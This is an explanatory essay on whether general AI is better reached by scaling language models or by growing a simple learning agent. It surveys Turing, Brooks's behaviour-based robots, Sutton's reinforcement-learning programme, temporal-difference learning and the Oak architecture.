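# Growing General Intelligence from a Simple Autonomous Agent or Scaling Up Language Models

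## The two routes and how they differ

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Researchers who hope to build one disagree about where to begin. Most of the industry takes the scaling route, training ever larger neural networks on human writing and then refining the result. A smaller group would take the bottom-up route, starting with a simple system that senses its surroundings and acts for itself, then gradually making it more complex. The Transmitter's *‘Digital humans’ in a virtual world*, which introduces an interview with the neuroscientist Robert Yang, describes the choice similarly and then presents a project that borrows from both routes. A combined route first trains a system on human data (text, video, game records and other traces of what people have said or done), then lets it learn from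 its own experience.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as "general", and this affects the choice of route. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores AI systems from 0 to 100 per cent on the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human thinking is not very general, and prefers definitions based on how fast a system adapts to new tasks. A system that has learned from a large body of text could do well on the first standard and poorly on the second, while a quick learner that has not yet learned much could do the reverse.

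### The basic terms

A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Numbers called weights set the strength of the connections between units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the first layers of an image network may come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into patterns such as faces. The network develops these detectors during training; nobody writes them by hand. If a network being trained to tell cats from dogs labels a cat as a dog, an algorithm shifts the weights slightly so that the same picture would get a better answer next time. After many such shifts, the weights hold what the network has learned.

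A large language model (LLM) is a large neural network that developers first train to predict the next piece of text. For example, after the words "The capital of France is", it should give a high probability to "Paris". This first and largest stage of training, called pretraining, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The model learns grammar, facts and habits of argument because they all help with the prediction. Later stages of training make the model more useful, for example as an assistant that answers questions.

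An agent senses its environment and acts on it to pursue goals. A robot vacuum cleaner is a simple agent that detects walls, moves around and works towards a clean floor. Developers can also turn an LLM into an agent by adding software that gives it a memory, a web browser and the ability to run commands. The agent can then look for a bug in a program, change the code, run the tests and try again.

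In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. A chess program trained this way might receive 1 for a win and −1 for a loss at the end of each game, then adjust its weights to make the moves that tend to lead to wins more likely.

Both routes use reinforcement learning, but they differ in how much knowledge comes from it. LLM developers reward a model for code that passes its tests or for correct mathematics. Most of what such a model knows still comes from pretraining, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), an overview of the rival approaches. On the bottom-up route, the agent has to learn far more by trial and error.

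### Turing's child machine

The choice between the two routes is about as old as the computer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing described the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He then asked how anyone could write a program good enough to play it. He produced about a thousand digits of program a day. He estimated that at that rate sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they discarded nothing, so a faster method seemed desirable to him.

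Turing's method was to program a child mind and educate it. He held that an adult mind is the product of its initial state at birth, its education, and its other experience. He hoped that the initial state was simple, like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." An experimenter would build a child machine, teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause doesn't have to wait for a helpful mutation to occur by chance.

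Turing described a method of teaching now recognisable as reinforcement learning. A punishment signal makes the events just before it less likely to recur, and a reward signal makes them more likely to. He saw that if the teacher has no other channel, the pupil receives no more information than the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to discover a poem by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, would be hit many times. So Turing wanted a second, "unemotional" channel, through which the teacher could give orders in a language.

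That second channel weakens the link people often draw between Turing's child machine and the views of Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a leading critic of the scaling route. Andrej Karpathy's post *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) makes this link, and Sutton made it himself in the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), when he told Dwarkesh Patel that the aim should be, in Turing's phrase, a machine that can learn from experience. Turing and Sutton agree about learning through interaction, but they are much further apart on teachers. Sutton regards formal schooling as an exception that should not guide theory ("Squirrels don't go to school"), whereas Turing planned something close to a school for his machine.

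Turing left open whether to make the child machine as simple as possible or to build in a complete system of logical inference. He had taught one such machine "a few things", but he thought his method was too unorthodox to call the experiment a success. Copeland and Proudfoot (1996) trace that remark to the "unorganised machines" of his 1948 work, which included randomly connected networks of neuron-like units.

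The paper closes with two places to start. One is a very abstract activity, such as chess. The other is a machine with the best sense organs that money can buy, which a teacher would instruct in English by pointing at things and naming them. Turing did not know which was right and thought both should be tried. Neither matches a present-day route exactly. Some programs have since learned chess by playing against themselves. LLMs have learned English, but from written text rather than from a teacher pointing at things.

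### Four differences

The choice between growing an agent and scaling a model involves several separate questions. In his conversation with Patel, Sutton objected that LLMs learn from what people said rather than from what happens, that they do not learn while in use, that they have no goals, and that their supposed head start is therefore not knowledge. Each objection identifies a real difference, but a system can differ from an LLM in one of these ways and match it in the others.

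The two routes differ in how much a system knows when it first acts in an environment. An LLM's network begins training with random weights, but by the time anyone uses it, it has trained on a large part of the internet. A grown agent, meaning one that the bottom-up route produces, would start acting with a few reflexes or little more than a rule for learning.

The two routes also differ in where knowledge comes from. Sutton defines experience as a stream of sensations, actions and rewards throughout an agent's life. Knowledge gained from this stream is about the stream, so the agent can check it by predicting what an action will lead to, acting, and observing the result. Language models learn from text, which records what other people found. Patel replied that human knowledge still gives a learner sensible first attempts, without which trial and error would rarely succeed at anything hard.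 Sutton answered that starting from human knowledge isn't harmful in principle, but that in practice researchers get locked into it and lose to methods that scale better. His claim rests on past cases and is as much about researchers' habits as about machines.

The two routes also differ in whether learning stops before use. Developers normally fix an LLM's weights when they release it. The model can still use whatever is in its current input, which is called in-context learning. If a user explains an office's filing rules at the start of a conversation, the model will follow them, but its weights don't change, and the user has to explain the rules again in a new conversation. Continual learning changes the weights throughout a system's working life. Khurram Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab with Sutton, considers this the main disagreement. He says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton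 and Khurram Javed* (2026) that any amount of pretraining is acceptable to him, as long as learning continues afterwards. He also names the autocomplete model in the coding tool Cursor as a partial exception among current products. Its makers update its weights with batches of data from many users.

The last difference is whether the system has goals of its own, meaning that it steers its actions towards some outcome in its environment. The system need not choose these goals, since evolution set the squirrel's and a designer sets the robot's. Sutton denies that predicting the next word is a goal in this sense, because the prediction has no influence on the text that arrives. Patel pointed to models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and seemed to have the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton allowed that models can have a goal in mathematics,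 but held that the empirical world is different. The difference between the two routes has become less clear as LLMs have come to be used as agents. The Transmitter objected that LLMs "don't do anything", which is a fair description of a model that only completes text but hardly fits one that writes and tests software.

The table sets out how five kinds of system compare.

| Case | Knowledge when it first acts | Source of knowledge | Learning during use | Goals |
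|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insect-like robot | A few reflexes | Mostly its designers | Little or none | Simple and built in, such as keeping clear of obstacles |
| Game player that learns by self-play | The rules of the game | Its own games | Usually stops before it plays opponents | Winning |
| Child machine with human teachers | Very little, or a built-in logic | Teachers and its own experience | Continues | Gaining reward; later, carrying out its teachers' orders |
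| Plain LLM | A great deal | People, through their text | In-context only | None in the outside world |
| LLM working as an agent | A great deal | Mainly people, with some trial and error | Mostly in-context, with the help of stored notes | Tasks that users set |

Where a system's knowledge comes from does not determine whether it keeps learning. The self-play program learns from its own play and the plain LLM from human data, yet both normally run with fixed weights. The child machine also learns from humans, but unlike the LLM it continues to learn. An argument against fixed weights is therefore not an argument against human data, although critics of LLMs often make both together.

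Advocates of the bottom-up route use "simple" and "small" to describe how much the system knows and how complicated it is at the beginning. Such a system may still need a lot of computation. DeepMind's program AlphaZero started with the rules of chess, shogi and Go and no human games. According to mpaluri's summary of the AlphaZero paper, 5,000 specialised chips generated its practice games while another 64 trained the network, and training for Go took about 13 days. Natural evolution is the extreme case. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, calls it a "remarkably unintelligent algorithm" that produced the human mind, and takes this as proof that a simple process can generate general intelligence. He adds that it needed "unfathomable amounts of computation".

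The network need not be small either, just as Turing's notebook can have very little written in it and still have many pages. Sutton and Javed told Sequoia Capital that they are aiming for a mind with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, which Javed concedes is impossible with current technology.

### Behaviour, inner workings and motives

The routes may also lead to different kinds of mind. A machine can resemble a person in only its behaviour, only its inner workings or only its motives.

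The imitation game tests only behaviour. Turing granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this objection very strong, but set it aside because a machine able to play the game would settle the matter well enough. One of his sample exchanges shows how much the test leaves out. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after about thirty seconds the answer is 105621, which is too low by 100, a mistake a person could easily make. A computer that printed the same wrong figure after the same delay would match a person's behaviour exactly, even if its circuits had produced the correct sum instantly.

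Motives and the behaviour associated with them can also occur separately. Karpathy, in *The space of minds* (2025), describes animal intelligence as a single point in a large space of possible minds. Natural selection produced it and gave animals drives for self-preservation, status and reproduction, along with fear, anger and disgust. In an interview that Willison (2025) quotes, Karpathy calls LLMs "ghosts" because their training imitates what people have put on the internet and does not repeat evolution. An LLM can write fluently about hunger without needing to eat, while a robot that had to keep its battery charged might have something closer to hunger but be unable to describe it.

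Human data may still shape a system's motives. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told the publication Transformer that models trained on a large sample of human thought seem to take on roughly ordinary human values. The article contrasts them with systems that learn from reward alone, whose inclinations depend much more on chance. If that is right, a system's motives depend more on where its knowledge comes from than on how simple it was at the start.

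Whether an agent grown by the bottom-up route would resemble people therefore depends on how it is raised. A child machine that grew up among people would learn from human teachers in a human language, and could pick up human ways. Its upbringing would still be odd. Turing doubted that it could attend an ordinary school, because the other children would make "excessive fun of it". An agent trained without human data would lack even that contact with people. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, has founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue learning from experience and play without imitating people. Clune expects that separate runs of a process that generates intelligence from scratch would produce "different, alien cultures", and counts the chance to meet them among the reasons to try.

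## The case for building a complete creature in stages

Rodney Brooks, who led the mobile robot group at the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, made the best-known early case for the bottom-up route. In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), he proposed building complete "Creatures" step by step, each in direct contact with the real world through perception and action. LLMs did not yet exist, and his opponents wrote programs that reasoned by applying rules to symbols for named things, such as boxes and bananas. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Brooks said that his method had nothing to do with neural networks.

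*Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) describes robots that the symbolic school had built too. Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute in the late 1960s, sensed the room, built an internal model of it, planned a path through the model, and only then moved. Although its engineers had simplified the rooms and used the most powerful computers they could get, Shakey was extremely slow, and most of the computing time went on perception and building the model. The CART, a robot at Stanford, lost track of its position when the shadows moved with the sun.

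### Why start with a whole creature

Brooks thought these researchers were wrong about which part of intelligence was hard, and he based this on how long evolution took to produce each part. By his dates, single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, the first vertebrates 550 million years ago, humans 2.5 million years ago and writing less than 5,000 years ago. He inferred that language, expert knowledge and reason are "all rather simple" once a creature can move around, sense its surroundings and keep itself alive.

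The dates support this less well than they seem to. Almost three billion of those years passed before there were any vertebrates, and for most of that time life had no eyes or legs, so we can't infer much from the delay about how hard it is to see or walk. Brooks also considers the possibility that symbols were the key invention, because progress became fast once evolution had them, in which case researchers could skip the early stages. He answers that robots that relied on symbols performed worse than robots with a carefully built connection to their sensors and motors. But he was comparing mobile robots of about 1990, and the result is weak evidence about tasks in which movement matters less.

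The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell draws a related lesson from evolution in *Free Agents* (2023), but he emphasizes agency, whereas Brooks emphasized perception and movement. Living things had to act on their own behalf from the start, and their knowledge mattered to them because it helped them survive. Mitchell therefore thinks that general intelligence has to develop through agency, and doubts that a collection of separate skills would ever produce it. Every general intelligence known so far did develop this way, which shows that the path can work. But they all share one ancestry, so their history doesn't show that every other path would fail.

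Brooks's other main reason was that researchers can miss the faults in a part of a mind when they test it alone. In symbolic research, the programmer usually typed in a tidy description of the scene and assumed that vision researchers would one day find a way to produce it automatically. In *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures*, he also writes that researchers who work in simulated worlds, where a short string of bits can describe everything, often overlook the uncertainty of real sensors. One real robot's compass gave different directions for north in different places. The reading at each place was consistent, but nobody could predict it without taking the compass there.

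Part of this argument is out of date. Brooks held that the technology of the time could not extract descriptions such as "chairs" from sensor readings. Neural networks now routinely label chairs in photographs, so a reasoning program can get at least some of the descriptions he thought unavailable.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had suggested something similar in a short commentary, "Why not the whole iguana?" (1978). Human intelligence is too complex to model all at once, so researchers simplify, usually by modeling one human skill, such as chess. Dennett proposed that they instead model a whole simpler creature, even an invented one such as a three-wheeled iguana from Mars.

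Brooks turned these reasons into a rule for building robots. Every stage should produce a complete robot that works in an ordinary environment, and the next stage should add to it without rebuilding it. The robot needs little internal description of its surroundings because it can always look again. Brooks repeatedly says that "the world is its own best model", since it is never out of date and leaves nothing out. The robot only has to sense it in the right way and often enough.

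In "The Animat Path to AI" (1991), Stewart Wilson proposed a version that relied more on learning. He wanted to start with simple but complete artificial creatures, which he called "animats", in simple environments, and then make the environments harder. Researchers would add new machinery only when the animats' existing ways of learning were no longer enough.

### One robot, three layers

Brooks called his design the subsumption architecture. Allen, the first robot to use it, measured distances to nearby objects with a ring of sonars and used the turning of its wheels to work out how far it had travelled (odometry). Brooks describes three layers of control.

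The lowest layer avoids obstacles. It treats each sonar echo as a force that pushes the robot away, and the force weakens with the square of the distance. If *d* is the distance to an obstacle and **u** is an arrow of length one that points towards it, the total push is

**F** = −Σ **u** / *d*²

with one term for each echo. An obstacle one metre away thus pushes four times as hard as one two metres away. When the total is large enough, the robot moves in the direction of **F**. In the middle of an empty room the pushes roughly cancel out and Allen stays where it is, but if someone walks up to it, it scurries away. A separate reflex stops the robot if it is moving forward and something is right in front of it.

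The second layer makes the robot wander. About every ten seconds, it picks a random direction and adds it to the push from the obstacles. The sum replaces the plain avoidance command, so Allen drifts around the room while still avoiding the furniture. The stopping reflex is unchanged.

The third layer uses the sonars to look for distant places and steers the robot towards them. Its chosen direction replaces the random one, and the robot again adds the push away from obstacles. If Allen is heading north towards a far doorway and a person comes close on its left, the push to the right turns it north-east. The third layer has no direct information about what the lower layers are doing, but it detects from the odometry that the robot has drifted off course and sends down a corrected heading.

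Each layer is a network of finite state machines, small programs that are always in one of a few states and change state when a message arrives or a timer runs out. To add a layer, a designer connects new wires to the existing network. A message on a new wire can inhibit an old wire, which briefly blocks the old wire's messages, or suppress it, which blocks those messages and sends the new wire's messages in their place. On most of the robots, a block lasted two clock ticks of 0.04 seconds each, so a higher layer had to keep sending messages to stay in control. If it stopped, the layer below took over again in less than a tenth of a second.

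Engineers designed every layer by hand. They decided what each layer should do, tested it on the robot, and fixed in the wiring which layer would win a conflict. Allen learned nothing. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson points out in *Modularity and Specialized Learning* that, for animals, evolution did most of the searching for good responses in advance. For these robots, the designers had to do that searching, drawing on existing design knowledge.

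### From insects to a humanoid

Brooks's group built a family of robots on this plan. Herbert, which Brooks presents as one of the more ambitious, wandered around offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks. The modules that produced its behaviour exchanged no messages. One module used a laser to find a can and line the robot up with it. The arm modules monitored the wheels and started moving the arm when the wheels stopped. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. A person could therefore hand Herbert a can, and the arm would pull back with it as if the robot had found the can.

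Genghis was a one-kilogram, six-legged walking robot. Its first layers let it stand up and then walk without sensing anything. Later layers used force sensors to adapt to rough ground and lift the legs over obstacles, and infrared sensors to follow a person. No part of the program held a model of the robot's position, or even of a single leg. The designers never had to change a layer that already worked. The Geophysical Institute's *Drop That Swatter* counts 57 behaviour circuits in Genghis. Only five coordinated the whole robot, and most of the others each served a single leg.

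In the 1990s Brooks moved from insect-like robots to a humanoid, Cog, which had a torso, arms, a head and moving eyes but no legs. He was aiming for something close to general-purpose intelligence. "We don't want our robots to be aliens," he told MIT News in 1994. *Alternative Essences of Intelligence* (Brooks, Breazeal and colleagues, 1998) gives two reasons for the human form. People would find it natural to interact with such a robot, so they could help it learn. A real body would also be subject to gravity, friction and human contact, which a simulation would have to compute.

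Unlike Allen, Cog also had to develop. Infants start with blurred vision and coarse control of their limbs, and Brooks and colleagues argue that this makes learning easier because the baby has less to deal with at first. In their example, Cog learned to point in two stages. It first learned which eye movement would bring an object into the centre of its view, then reused what it had learned to work out which arm movement would point at the object. This was a much smaller task than learning to point from nothing. Cog similarly learned to locate sounds by checking them against what it saw, since things that make a noise often move.

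Some of Cog's skills needed hardly any control. Each arm joint was driven by its own oscillator, which adjusted its rhythm to the forces at that joint and had no connection to the other oscillators. The two arms moved without coordination until someone gave the robot a Slinky to hold. The spring linked the arms physically, and they began to move in sync.

By 1998 Cog and the group's related robot heads could find faces and eyes, imitate a person's nod and grasp objects. Brooks and colleagues describe these skills as components they were only beginning to combine. They still had to work out how the robot could learn to communicate, use old skills in new settings, and act coherently when its subsystems had conflicting goals. An account on the Genetic Literacy Project's website mentions a hope that Cog would develop more complex behaviour, perhaps even speech, through social contact. The achievements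 it lists are more modest, such as making eye contact and throwing and catching a ball.

People's reactions to Cog were a poor guide to its progress. *A Talk by Rodney Brooks* recalls that the robot seemed "eerily human" when it turned its eyes and then its head towards a sound. It seemed so even to the graduate students who had designed it and knew how simple its workings were.

In "Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals" (2001), an early statement of what became developmental robotics, Juyang Weng and colleagues generalized the idea of a robot that develops. Engineers ordinarily know a robot's task and program or train it for that task. Weng and colleagues proposed that engineers instead write a general developmental program before they know the tasks. People would then raise the robot by interacting with it, much as Turing had imagined for his child machine. Cog fit this proposal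 only partly, because its engineers still chose which skills it would learn and in what order.

### Why the robots stopped getting more complex

Bryson credits Brooks's style of design with major advances in mobile robots and virtual reality, but reports that the agents' complexity levelled off before they reached animal intelligence. She gives two causes. The first is that an agent has to learn some things for itself, such as the peculiarities of its own body and surroundings, and the method had no systematic way to include learning. The second is that choosing between behaviours becomes exponentially harder to program as they become more numerous and complex. For example, ten behaviours that can each be on or off have 1,024 possible combinations, and twenty have more than a million. Genghis avoided much of this problem because so few of its circuits dealt with the whole robot.

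Bryson gives the example of a robot that patrols an office. At some junctions, the correct turn depends on where the robot has just been or where it needs to go next. The junction looks the same each time, so the robot needs a memory or a plan to choose correctly. Designers can add one, but each such addition makes it harder to decide which behaviour should be in control.

Brooks anticipated the difficulty in 1990, when he listed problems that his approach had to solve soon. They included how to make more than about a dozen behaviour modules work together, and how to automate building the modules and the connections between them.

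Other researchers tried to work around the problem by putting a conventional planner on top of the reactive layers. Brooks objected in 1991 that this improved performance a little but only delayed the planner reaching its limits. But by the late 1990s, according to Bryson, these hybrid robots had outperformed purely reactive ones by so much that two significant publications declared the hybrid approach superior.

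Bryson thinks proponents of the pure approach gave up on learning too early. Researchers soon began adding learning to Brooks's modules, but the appeal of doing without internal representations stifled that work. In her own design, each module has the memory it needs for what it has to learn, and a separate part of the system chooses between modules. She does not want the agent to learn everything, because she thinks it will learn faster and better the more information its designer builds in. If she is right, the plateau is stronger evidence against building layers without learning than against starting with something simple.

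### Creatures without concepts

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, doubts that better coordination would be enough. He agrees with Brooks that a surprising amount of behaviour needs no thought. Someone doing a jigsaw puzzle, for instance, does not have to plan ahead, because a piece either fits or it doesn't, and one correct move never spoils another. But much of human life involves decisions that people can't make just from what is in view. A person making tea for guests has to work out how many cups to bring and how to stack the tray so that it survives the walk to the parlour.

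Kirsh argues that such tasks require concepts. To have the concept of red, a creature must be able to pick out what red apples and red paint have in common, and to consider whether other things might be red too. Concepts let it think about things that are out of sight or have not happened yet. Someone who hears that a friend has broken his legs will expect crutches, and will recognise him from a distance. A robot that responds only to what its sensors register now cannot use this information.

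Concepts also help a creature transfer a skill from one object to another. A robot that finds soda cans by looking for a streak of red and a shiny circle can't use those cues to find a coffee cup. Its designers will have to add more machinery unless it can represent what cans and cups have in common. Kirsh finds a similar limit in the robots' motives. A simple robot might open the refrigerator and take whatever meets its strongest need, but it could not turn down a bad breakfast in exchange for a voucher for a five-course lunch.

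When critics say that his robots cannot do some particular thing, Brooks replies that people do not usually complain that a medical diagnosis program can't climb mountains, and that an elephant has an intelligence worth studying although it does not play chess. He admits that this reply is in tension with his claim to have found the foundation of intelligence as a whole, and he asks to be allowed to work towards it in steps, as his rivals do. That request is reasonable, but it does not answer Kirsh's point that success with insect-like behaviour is weak evidence about the later steps.

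Brooks also denied that he had ruled out every kind of internal representation. A later history of the debate, also titled *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his reply that a robot may have "partial models of the world". He did reject the representation schemes of traditional AI and explicit representations of goals. In *New Approaches to Robotics*, he writes that recent robots had used representations, expectations, plans, goals and learning, though not in the traditional way.

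Brooks's best example is Toto, a robot that made maps. As he describes it, Toto followed walls and corridors and assigned one of a set of identical modules to each new landmark it recognised. Links joined the modules for neighbouring places. When someone pressed a button to send Toto somewhere, activation spread from the goal module along the links and guided the robot there, although no part of the system held the whole route. After some additions to the network, Toto could also find its place on the map again after getting lost.

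Toto is a partial answer to Kirsh's objection, because it could act on information about places it could not currently sense. But Brooks himself says its landmarks were records that certain detectors had fired as the robot moved, not objective things in the world, so they were not concepts in Kirsh's sense. A person could not tell Toto that a corridor on its map was closed, because the map had no connection to anything people say.

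Kirsh suggests another reason why the higher mental skills might have appeared so quickly in the last stage of evolution. Language lets people store precise information and pass it on, and culture spreads information much faster than genes do. If so, the short time is a sign of how powerful language is and does not show that reasoning is simple. A designer would then have some reason to begin with language, although evolution produced language only in creatures that could already see and move.

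### Whether the creature needs a body

In *Intelligence without Robots*, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni (1993) granted that researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but denied that this required robots, since an operating system or a database is also a real environment. He argued that experiments there cost less and take less expertise than experiments with robots, and leave researchers free to study planning instead of the mechanics of perception and movement. Work on a software robot, or softbot, had led his group to study how an agent can plan with incomplete information and keep planning while it acts. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a later version that acted by sending e-mail, transferring files and logging in to other computers. Its "sensors" were internet services such as Archie and Gopher, which people used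 to find files and documents.

Brooks's case against simulated worlds, which he made before Etzioni replied to him, applies only in part to softbots. Other people use and change the internet for their own reasons, and a softbot never has complete information about it. Nobody built the internet as a miniature world for experiments, so it meets Brooks's own condition that a creature should work in a world that already exists for some other purpose.

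On the other hand, everything a softbot senses is already symbolic. A file name reads the same every time, unlike the compass that gave different directions for north. A softbot therefore never has to turn raw sensation into a description, and Brooks dismissed typed input and output for this reason. How much this matters depends on the task, since a robot that clears a table has to interpret raw sensation and an agent that repairs software doesn't. LLM agents run commands and browse the web much as Etzioni's softbot did, and they were developed from human text without going through the stages Brooks thought had to come first.

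## The case for learning everything from experience

Brooks's engineers wrote every behaviour their robots had. Richard Sutton and David Silver also want to start with a complete agent, but one whose designer supplies only general methods of learning and planning. The agent learns everything else from experience. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) aims for agents that are "complex only because they interact with a complex world" over a long time. Sutton told an audience at MIT that the core of such an agent might take about five pages of code (The Tech, *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13*, 2026).

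### Goals, reward and knowledge

Sutton uses the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. The agent pursues reward, and the reward can be for almost anything. Sutton told Patel that a chess player's reward could come from winning and a squirrel's from getting nuts. He thinks an agent should also earn some reward for understanding its surroundings better.

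His proposed agent has four parts. A policy chooses what to do in the present situation. A value function estimates how much reward lies ahead. Perception works out the present situation from new sensations and a record of earlier ones. A world model predicts what will happen, including the results of the agent's own actions. All four parts keep learning for as long as the agent runs.

Patel worried, as Turing had, that reward alone carries too little information. A new employee, for example, has to learn far more about clients and colleagues than occasional successes or failures could convey. Turing's solution was a teacher who used language, but Sutton answered that most learning comes from the agent's other senses rather than from reward. The world model learns from every sensation, because each one confirms or contradicts a prediction.

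Sutton's view that knowledge is about the agent's own stream of experience works well for a fact such as whether a door is unlocked, which the agent can check by pushing. Historical facts fit this view less easily, since no action will show the agent who won a battle a thousand years ago. At most, the agent could predict what it would read in a book or hear from a historian, and it would still be relying on other people.

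In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that a system limited to human data would inherit human mistakes. A system trained on human thinking from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical event by spirits, and one trained on thinking from 300 years ago would have used Newton's laws. People moved past each way of thinking by making predictions, running experiments and revising their principles. This is a good reason to let a machine run experiments, but a weaker reason to keep human knowledge from it, because the physicists who went beyond Newton's laws had studied them first.

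### The Bitter Lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues from seventy years of AI research that general methods able to use more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Building in knowledge helps at first, and researchers find it satisfying. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and within a few years methods that can use more of it overtake those that can't. Built-in knowledge may even get in the way, because it makes a program more complicated and harder to combine with general methods.

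Sutton gave four examples. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. About twenty years later, Go programs also succeeded through search, combined with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers stopped using hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes once neural networks could learn better ones.

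He concluded that designers should build in only the methods an agent uses to make discoveries. "We want AI agents that can discover like we can," he wrote. He thought that building in people's discoveries made it harder to see how discovery works.

Supporters of the scaling route often cite the same essay. They argue, as Patel told Sutton, that LLMs are the only scalable way anyone has found to use enormous amounts of computation to learn about the world. Sutton partly agrees. He told Sequoia Capital that LLMs are both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. They made it possible to use far more computation, but they depend on what people have written, and the internet is finite. He calls them a scientific breakthrough in the use of language, which he estimates is no more than a quarter of intelligence. He expects agents that learn from experience to overtake LLMs, which would make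 LLMs another case where relying on human knowledge helped at first but was eventually outperformed.

The essay can't settle this dispute, because "human knowledge" can mean either rules that people write into a program or knowledge that a program learns from human data. The chess researchers wrote their knowledge in as rules. LLM developers write in very little, and the network learns the rest from text. Modern speech recognition, one of the essay's examples of success, learned from what Sutton called "huge training sets", which were recordings of people talking. By that standard, LLMs also fit the approach the essay favours. Three years after the essay, in the Alberta Plan, Sutton and colleagues took a stricter view and listed human-labelled training sets among the things that do not scale well with computation. Of the essay's four cases, only the board games offer much support for this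 view, since the successful speech and vision systems both learned from human data.

Sutton told Patel that the lesson was an observation about seventy years of history and need not hold for the next seventy.

### Learning from a wrong prediction

Sutton's best-known technical contribution is temporal-difference learning, a way for an agent to learn from each step without waiting to see how everything turns out. The agent tries to maximise its discounted return, which is the sum of its future rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

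*G* = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

The discount rate γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, the next reward counts in full, the one after it counts for 0.9 of its size, and the third for 0.81.

The agent cannot know its future rewards, so it keeps an estimate *V*(*s*) of the return it can expect from each situation *s*. Suppose it acts, receives a reward *r* and finds itself in a new situation *s′*. It now has a slightly better basis for judging how good *s* was, because one of the rewards is no longer a guess. The temporal-difference error is the gap between the new judgement and the old one:

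δ = *r* + γ*V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*)

The agent then moves its old estimate a small part of the way towards the new judgement. The step size α (alpha) sets how far:

new *V*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) + αδ

For example, suppose the agent's estimate of the return from its situation is 2. It acts, receives a reward of 1, and reaches a situation with an estimated return of 3. With γ = 0.9, the error is 1 + 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 1.7, which means the outcome was better than predicted. With a step size of 0.1, the new estimate is 2 + 0.1 × 1.7 = 2.17. If the same thing happens again, the error shrinks to 1.53 and the estimate rises to about 2.32. After many repetitions, the estimate settles near 3.7 and the error disappears.

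The error can also improve the policy. A positive error means the last action led to something better than the agent expected, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat that action. In Sutton's example, a chess player captures a piece. The game may last another forty moves, but the player's estimate of winning rises at once, which reinforces the capture. Sutton thinks the same process could work for a person who spends ten years building a company, since each sign of progress raises the estimate of success and reinforces the steps that led to it.

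The method's weakness is that the agent corrects one estimate using another. If *V*(*s′*) is badly wrong, the agent will adjust *V*(*s*) in the wrong direction. Actual rewards correct such mistakes only as the agent repeatedly meets the same or similar situations. This works well in backgammon. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon used temporal-difference learning on games against itself and came to play about as well as the best human players. A founder who starts one company in ten years has far fewer chances to correct a bad estimate.

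### The Oak architecture

An agent that thought only one muscle movement or motor command ahead could never plan a journey, which takes millions of them. To solve this, Sutton proposes an architecture called Oak, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a reusable course of action, such as walking to the station, with a rule for when to stop. *The Oak Architecture*, a NeurIPS abstract of a talk by Sutton, describes a five-step cycle.

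A robot that delivers parcels in an office building might receive a reward for each delivery and a penalty for each collision, without being told what a lift is.

1. The robot makes a feature, which is a signal that it computes from other signals. By combining what it already detects, it arrives at a feature that is high when a pair of metal doors stands open in front of it.
2. It sets itself a subtask, which is to reach a situation where this feature is high while giving up as little ordinary reward as possible.
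3. It learns an option that solves the subtask. After a lot of trial and error, it can drive to the lift from anywhere on the floor without hitting people, and it stops when it gets there.
4. It learns a model of the option. The model might predict that the drive from the mail room takes ten time steps, involves no collisions and ends at the open lift.
5. It plans with the model. It can now treat the whole drive as a single move and compare it with other moves, such as taking the ramp.

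To compare them, the robot adds up the reward it expects along the way and the discounted value of where it will end up. If being at the lift has a value of 5 and γ is 0.99, the drive is worth 0 + 0.99¹⁰ × 5, or about 4.52. If the ramp is worth 4.1, the robot heads for the lift. It can also raise its estimate for the mail room to 4.52 before it moves.

Then the cycle repeats. The robot might next make a feature whose value is high on the third floor, learn to get there using the lift, and later plan a whole morning's deliveries floor by floor. The robot also tracks how useful each feature, option and model has been. In the Alberta Plan, Sutton and colleagues give the example of a model that never helps with planning. The agent eventually deletes it, along with its option and subtask, and uses the space to try a different feature.

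The drive to the lift is a little like a layer in Brooks's robot Allen, since later skills build on it. But Brooks's engineers had to choose and connect the layers themselves, while in Oak the agent would do this.

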